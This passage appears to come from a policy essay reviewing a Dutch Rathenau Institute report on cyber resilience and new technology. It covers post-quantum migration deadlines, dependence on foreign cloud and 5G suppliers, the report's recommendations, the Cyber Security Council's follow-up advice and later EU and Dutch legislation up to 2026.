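- By the end of 2030, high-risk uses should have changed over, including critical infrastructure such as water, energy, health care and finance.
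- By the end of 2035, all other uses should have followed.

This is faster than the report's twenty years, but not fast enough to protect everything. A medical file that a hospital sends under the old encryption in December 2030 may remain sensitive until 2060. Some companies, however, find the schedule too tight. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition Shares Views on EU Roadmap on Post-Quantum Cryptography* argues for a single deadline of 2035, because many member states have no guidance yet and each may define "high risk" differently. A single deadline would be simpler, but data that must stay secret the longest would be exposed for five more years.

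In 2021 the Netherlands set up a programme for quantum-safe encryption in central government, and in 2023 the AIVD, TNO and CWI published a migration handbook. In answers given in 2024, the minister called for organisations with sensitive data or long-lived infrastructure to migrate first and warned against waiting for quantum communication, which the government did not consider mature enough to protect information. In October 2026 the cabinet presented a national quantum strategy. Its announcement, Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet* (2026), describes the threat to information and cyber security as the technology's greatest danger. According to Ivezic's *Netherlands Quantum Strategy Sets PQC Deadlines to 2035* (2026), the strategy sets targets for central government up to 2035.

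### Encryption and AI

Van Boheemen and colleagues treated AI and the breaking of encryption as separate subjects. The American intelligence agency NSA connected them on 2 December 2026. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency called for an immediate move to new encryption after private warnings from leading AI companies, and said that adversaries were already harvesting data. Alspach (2026) reported in *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* that the companies had found ways to affect existing encryption, but the NSA did not specify which standards. Experts told Alspach that AI might find weaknesses well before a sufficiently powerful quantum computer arrives.

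A day later, the NCSC and a Dutch programme for quantum-safe cryptography urged organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, also citing the speed of AI development. They singled out systems that hold medical data or state secrets and systems that support vital processes, according to Hart van Nederland's *NCSC waarschuwt organisaties voor cyberaanvallen* (2026).

American officials saw no immediate threat, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The report described the problem as one very large move, from encryption that a quantum computer can break to encryption that it cannot. One move may not be enough, because the new methods also depend on mathematical problems being hard, and AI may find weaknesses in those methods too. Otto therefore regards "agility", the ability to replace one method with another quickly, as a better measure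 of readiness than faith in any particular method. For a hospital, that means asking its suppliers for equipment whose encryption it can change more than once.

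## What did the report recommend, and what came of it?

Much of the advice in *Cyber resilience with new technology* concerns dependence on a few foreign suppliers, especially in cloud computing, where customers store data and run software on a supplier's machines over the internet. Van Boheemen and colleagues saw benefits as well as dangers in the cloud, since cloud companies know more about security than most of their customers do. In a survey they cited, 80 per cent of chief technology officers said they could not fully guarantee their own organisation's cyber resilience.

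A ministry that runs most of its processes at one cloud company stops working when that company has an outage. The company may also be able to read, reuse or share the ministry's data without asking. Leaving the company is expensive, a problem known as vendor lock-in. Some suppliers had stopped selling software that customers could run on their own computers, so customers who wanted to keep the product had to move to the cloud.

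*Cyber Resilience with New Technology* identified a similar problem in 5G, where five companies (Huawei, Nokia, Ericsson, Cisco and ZTE) held 90 per cent of the market for network equipment. Many people feared that Huawei might pass intercepted data to the Chinese government. A British evaluation centre had also found that the company left known weaknesses in its software, even after the centre had complained about them. But the report warned against blaming Huawei alone, because 5G equipment is so complex that hardly any supplier can prove its equipment contains no hidden weaknesses.

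The argument is weaker for 5G than for the cloud, where a ministry could not find a European provider the size of Amazon. A Dutch telecom company that wanted to avoid Chinese equipment could buy within the EU, from Nokia in Finland or Ericsson in Sweden.

Van Boheemen and colleagues also gave figures to show that Europe was falling behind. Private investment in AI was a fifth of that in the United States. China was patenting more than 500 quantum inventions a year, compared with a few dozen in Europe. The EU came ninth in a ranking of countries by their cyber security companies, behind New Zealand and Hong Kong. That ranking is a poor measure of dependence because it corrects for the size of the economy, so a small country can rank high without supplying much of the world's security software.

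### Three remedies

The report's first recommendation was to use technical tools, most of which already existed. Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) limit how much personal data people share or expose. With the Dutch system IRMA, for example, someone buying alcohol can prove they are old enough without showing the other details on their identity card. Encryption keeps a cloud company from reading the data it stores. Open data standards and open source software, whose code anyone may inspect, make it cheaper to switch to another supplier.

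None of these tools solves the whole problem. Encryption doesn't keep files available during an outage. Software also usually has to decrypt data before it can work with them, so encryption does more for a ministry that only stores files in the cloud than for one that also processes them there. The report mentions homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with data that stay encrypted, as a possible solution. Open source code is not automatically safe either. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 went unnoticed for a long time, although anyone could have found it.

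The experts disagreed about whether the government should keep its data in the Netherlands. Some thought this would give it more control, while others thought the location hardly mattered if the encryption was strong enough. Strong encryption does keep data secret wherever it is stored, but it does not help if a foreign supplier cuts off the government's access.

The second remedy was to set stricter conditions when buying digital products and services. Several experts recommended the Ministry of Defence's security rules for suppliers, known as ABDO, as a model. These rules sort whatever needs protection into four categories, by the damage its exposure would cause, and set requirements for each. Since 2017 they have included a chapter on IT, with a checklist that covers encryption, cloud computing and the appointment of a cyber security officer. Other experts doubted that every rule was useful.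 For instance, a supplier's employees in positions of trust must all be Dutch, which does not help if too few Dutch people have the skills.

The Ministry of Defence can make such demands because its suppliers want its orders, but a single hospital has no such power over Microsoft. The report therefore recommended that the national government and providers of vital services draw up conditions together, preferably at EU level.

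Someone also has to check that buyers follow the rules. Dutch public bodies that spent €50,000 or more on a digital product or service already had to choose safer internet standards or explain why they had not. Many hospitals' websites still did not comply.

The experts disagreed most about the third remedy, a larger Dutch or European IT industry. Some said the Netherlands and the EU invested too little and let foreign technology companies buy up promising start-ups. Others thought European suppliers could never match the research budgets of the largest companies, and that stricter purchasing conditions would achieve more. The report quoted Jeff Moss, founder of the Black Hat hackers' conference, who thought that perhaps twenty companies in the world could make a substantial difference to cyber resilience.

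Van Boheemen and colleagues replied that the remedies could be combined. They wanted at least a small domestic industry, so that the government and vital suppliers could buy protection for state secrets and other "crown jewels" from companies they trusted. They thought it would help if these companies were Dutch or European, but did not consider it essential. Post-quantum cryptography looked like a good place to start because Dutch universities were strong in it. The British company PQShield was already hiring experts with government support, and the researchers saw nothing similar in the Netherlands.

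*Cyber Resilience with New Technology* criticised Dutch innovation policy for being too general. For years, about 90 per cent of innovation funding had been tax relief that did not favour any particular technology. A separate subsidy programme for small companies could have been more selective, but its 43 chosen cyber security projects ranged from authentication methods to training courses. The report pointed to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which works with developers from an early stage and buys the results. Germany had set up a similar agency in 2018, with €200 million for five years, while DARPA had almost €3 billion a year.

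That is a difference of more than seventy to one per year, but the comparison is not quite fair because DARPA funds all kinds of military technology, not only cyber security. The figures show that Dutch funding was spread thinly and that the Germans were spending little, but they do not settle the experts' disagreement or show that a more focused programme would produce companies able to compete with Amazon. A specialised firm that helps a ministry replace its encryption is a much more realistic goal, and the report makes a better case for it.

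### The other advice

*Cyber Resilience with New Technology* recommended that every organisation start with a risk analysis by its board. Boards often leave digital matters to the IT department, but only the board can decide which data and processes are critical, which risks are acceptable, and whether something needs to be connected to the internet at all. The Netherlands had no generally accepted method for such an analysis, though Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that manages the country's main roads and waterways, had written its own.

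Cyber Resilience with New Technology called on the government to set an example by using two-factor login, strong encryption and privacy-enhancing technologies. The government was not in a good position to do so, because the Netherlands Court of Audit had just found "serious problems" in the information security of several public bodies, and more shortcomings than the year before. Some experts complained that responsibility was scattered across ministries. The report suggested putting one ministry in charge of central government's cyber resilience, as the United Kingdom had done.

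The report also recommended that the government and vital suppliers act more often as launching customers, placing early orders for new products, and that the government invest risk capital in promising companies. It called for smaller and simpler tenders, because start-ups could rarely compete for the existing ones.

For legislation, the report favoured open norms, which prescribe a result and leave the method free. (The English edition confusingly calls them "open standards", almost the same term it uses for data formats.) A 2018 Dutch law, for example, requires vital suppliers to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect data. Such a law does not go out of date when the technology changes, but companies cannot easily tell whether they comply. The report therefore recommended clear guidelines, and regulators with enough staff and expertise to enforce them.

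Certificates would show buyers that a product met minimum requirements. The EU had just created a framework for them but kept certification voluntary, partly to avoid raising the cost of entering the market. Consumer organisations were disappointed, and some of the experts stressed the importance of mandatory certification. Even a mandatory certificate has limits, because nobody can yet prove that a complete digital product is safe.

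*Cyber Resilience with New Technology* also urged the Netherlands, or preferably the EU, to take a larger part in setting international standards, which large technology companies dominate because they can spare the experts to attend the meetings. In *Risico's en kansen van quantumcomputers*, Dubbeld quotes Van Boheemen as going further and suggesting that the country acquire and patent key technology. That could earn money, but it fits badly with open standards because a patent holder can charge others for using the technology or refuse them permission.

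Finally, the report called for more training, because almost all its other recommendations depended on it. One professional association estimated that the world was short of three million cyber security specialists. Without such specialists, a ministry cannot write strict purchasing conditions and a regulator cannot check whether a company has followed an open norm.

Most of this is sensible, but the list is long, and the report's conclusions give no costs or deadlines and little sense of priority. That is easier to understand because the report was written for the Cyber Security Council (CSR), not parliament, and the council would choose among the proposals when preparing its own advice.

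### What the council did with it

The CSR published its advice, the fifth of that year, on 18 September 2020 and addressed it to the minister of justice and security and the state secretary for economic affairs. Lieutenant General Onno Eichelsheim, a member of the council and deputy commander of the Dutch armed forces, explained the advice in Security Management's *Zonder inzet nieuwe technologieën is cyberweerbaarheid niet te garanderen*. He said the country was missing opportunities because its knowledge of new technology was fragmented.

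| Subject | Rathenau report | CSR advice, as the trade press described it |
|---|---|---|
| Following new technology | Government should anticipate it better | Government should publish a yearly overview of relevant developments |
| Coordination | Consider one ministry for central government's cyber resilience | More direction of cooperation between government, business and science, with a multi-year programme and funding |
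| Buying new products | Government and vital suppliers as launching customers; simpler tenders | Government as launching customer more often |
| Europe | Joint purchasing conditions; a larger say in standards | Cooperation, for example through the European Defence Fund |

The yearly overview was a useful addition. Van Boheemen and colleagues had found it hard to learn how much public bodies knew about new technology, and an overview would at least give those bodies the same information. The proposal on launching customers received the most attention. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, opened its article with it and quoted Eichelsheim as saying that the cabinet had to keep investing in new technology "because the bad guys do this too".

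Neither article mentions stricter purchasing conditions, PETs, certification, a single responsible ministry or the Rathenau Institute. News articles leave things out, so the advice may have covered more of the report than these two show.

The council's emphasis was different, however. According to Security Management's *CSR Jaaroverzicht 2020 in teken van coronapandemie*, its main conclusion was that the country could no longer guarantee its cyber resilience without new technologies or new uses of existing ones. *Cyber Resilience with New Technology* had also called new technology a necessity, but added that it had little point while organisations neglected passwords and updates. The word "guarantee" is also odd, because the Rathenau Institute had told the government in two earlier reports that absolute security does not exist.

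The council's text on dependence, which probably comes from the same advice, is better evidence of the report's influence. The security network HSD reproduces it in its *Trends in Security Information*. The council writes that large foreign companies lead in developing and implementing AI, quantum computing, and satellite and 5G networks. The Rathenau summary contains almost the same sentence, with the same technologies in the same order. The council also shared the worry about vendor lock-in.

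But the council was more optimistic about Dutch strengths. It rated the country strong or very strong in quantum computing, encryption, photonics (light-based technology) and lithography (printing patterns on computer chips), whereas Van Boheemen and colleagues had doubted that any European company would bring a quantum computer to market. The council also argued that large-scale use of AI requires enormous computing power, so whoever controls the cloud will control part of the basis for future research, a point Van Boheemen and colleagues had not developed. It asked the government to define which data needed protection for geopolitical reasons, and promised separate advice on Europe's digital autonomy, meaning its ability to control its own data and systems.

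That advice probably came in May 2021, when the council said the government had to support the Dutch cyber security industry or risk depending too much on American and Chinese companies, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch must up level of home-grown cyber security* (2021). This matches the Rathenau report's third remedy, though many others in Europe were making the same argument by then.

The council's other large advice of 2021 came instead from a request by the minister of justice and security, who had asked how much the next cabinet should invest. The Cyber Security Raad recommended at least €833 million over the cabinet's term, on top of existing spending. Security Management's *Cyber Security Raad adviseert investering van 833 miljoen euro* lists research, education and suppliers' duty of care for safe products among the priorities. The Rathenau Institute had raised all of these, but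 the overlap does not show that the council took them from the 2020 report.

### Press, parliament and cabinet

On the day the report came out, Security Management's *Nieuwe technologie noodzakelijk voor digitale weerbaarheid* repeated its main points, largely in the Rathenau Institute's own words. It also quoted the institute's director, Melanie Peters, who said that European companies could make products that respected European values such as privacy and autonomy. This is more a hope than a finding, since European companies can also neglect their customers' privacy. HSD's trend monitor reproduced part of the report's summary.

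The institute took some of the report's advice to parliament in September 2020, two months after the first auction of 5G frequencies, in a message titled *5G-debat behoeft meer diepgang* (2020). Three of the message's five points drew on the report. Opponents of 5G had set fire to transmission masts that spring, and the institute feared that a polarised debate about health and Huawei would draw attention away from other questions.

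The institute repeated the report's warning against concentrating on a single supplier. It asked members to press the cabinet for more expertise, a sharper research agenda and tenders that would attract start-ups. It also advised the government to get involved in the standards for 6G, which companies were already discussing. The 6G recommendation made good use of the report because it turned general advice about standards into a specific step the government could take at that time.

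There appears to be no published cabinet reply to the CSR's advice of September 2020, no parliamentary debate about the Rathenau report and no published criticism of it. The lack of criticism probably means that few people outside the field examined the report closely.

Dubbeld gives a more favourable account. She writes that the report formed the basis of the CSR's advice, although she wrongly says that the council addressed the advice to the lower house of parliament. She adds that "concrete" steps had followed, namely an innovation platform at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and active support for innovations that improve security. She says this in her own words and quotes Van Boheemen only on the founding of Quantum Delta NL, a centre for quantum technology. He took its founding as a sign that the field was getting organised, but did not claim credit for it.

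The report clearly contributed to the advice, since the council ordered it for that purpose and seems to have borrowed from its text. Its influence on the later steps is less certain. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer in the first half of 2020, the cabinet had already named the government's role as launching customer and argued that independent knowledge would prevent too much reliance on other countries. According to a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet had also used the first one to propose a public-private platform for cyber security research, innovation and education. The platform was to succeed Dcypher, the organisation behind the national research agenda, after Dcypher closed on 1 October 2020. If this is the platform Dubbeld meant, the cabinet had proposed it before the CSR gave its advice.

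### The proposals in 2026

Product security has changed the most. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to design products with digital elements securely and to repair weaknesses during a support period. Under the act as adopted, the duty to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting has applied since September 2026, and most other duties apply from December 2027. The act goes further than the voluntary certificates of 2020, but it is not the mandatory certification that some of the experts had in mind, because manufacturers may assess most products themselves.

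The Cyberbeveiligingswet, the Dutch law that implements the EU's NIS2 directive on the security of important organisations, covers more sectors than the law of 2018. NIS2 keeps the open norm that security measures must be appropriate and proportionate, and makes boards responsible for approving them. This is close to what Van Boheemen and colleagues wanted, though there is no evidence that they influenced either European law. The Netherlands missed the EU's deadline of October 2024, and the bill was still before parliament in January 2026.

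In Security Management's *Cyber Security Raad waarschuwt*, the CSR asks the new cabinet for enough money to implement and supervise both laws, and warns of a growing shortage of specialists. *Cyber Resilience with New Technology* raised the same two concerns in 2020.

Policy on foreign cloud services has moved less clearly in the direction the report recommended. In 2022 the cabinet allowed ministries to use commercial cloud services under certain conditions, though not for state secrets. This resembles the second remedy, in which the government accepts foreign suppliers but sets terms. In March 2025 the lower house adopted motions calling for less dependence on American technology companies, which is closer to the third remedy.

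Industrial policy has moved even more slowly. Adriaansens (2024), then minister of economic affairs, wrote to parliament about cyber security in the National Technology Strategy. She said that public-private cooperation, European cooperation and sufficient funding could be important, but left the choices to the next cabinet. In January 2026, the Cyber Security Raad was still asking for joint investment with European partners (*CSR Brief aan de informateur*, 2026).
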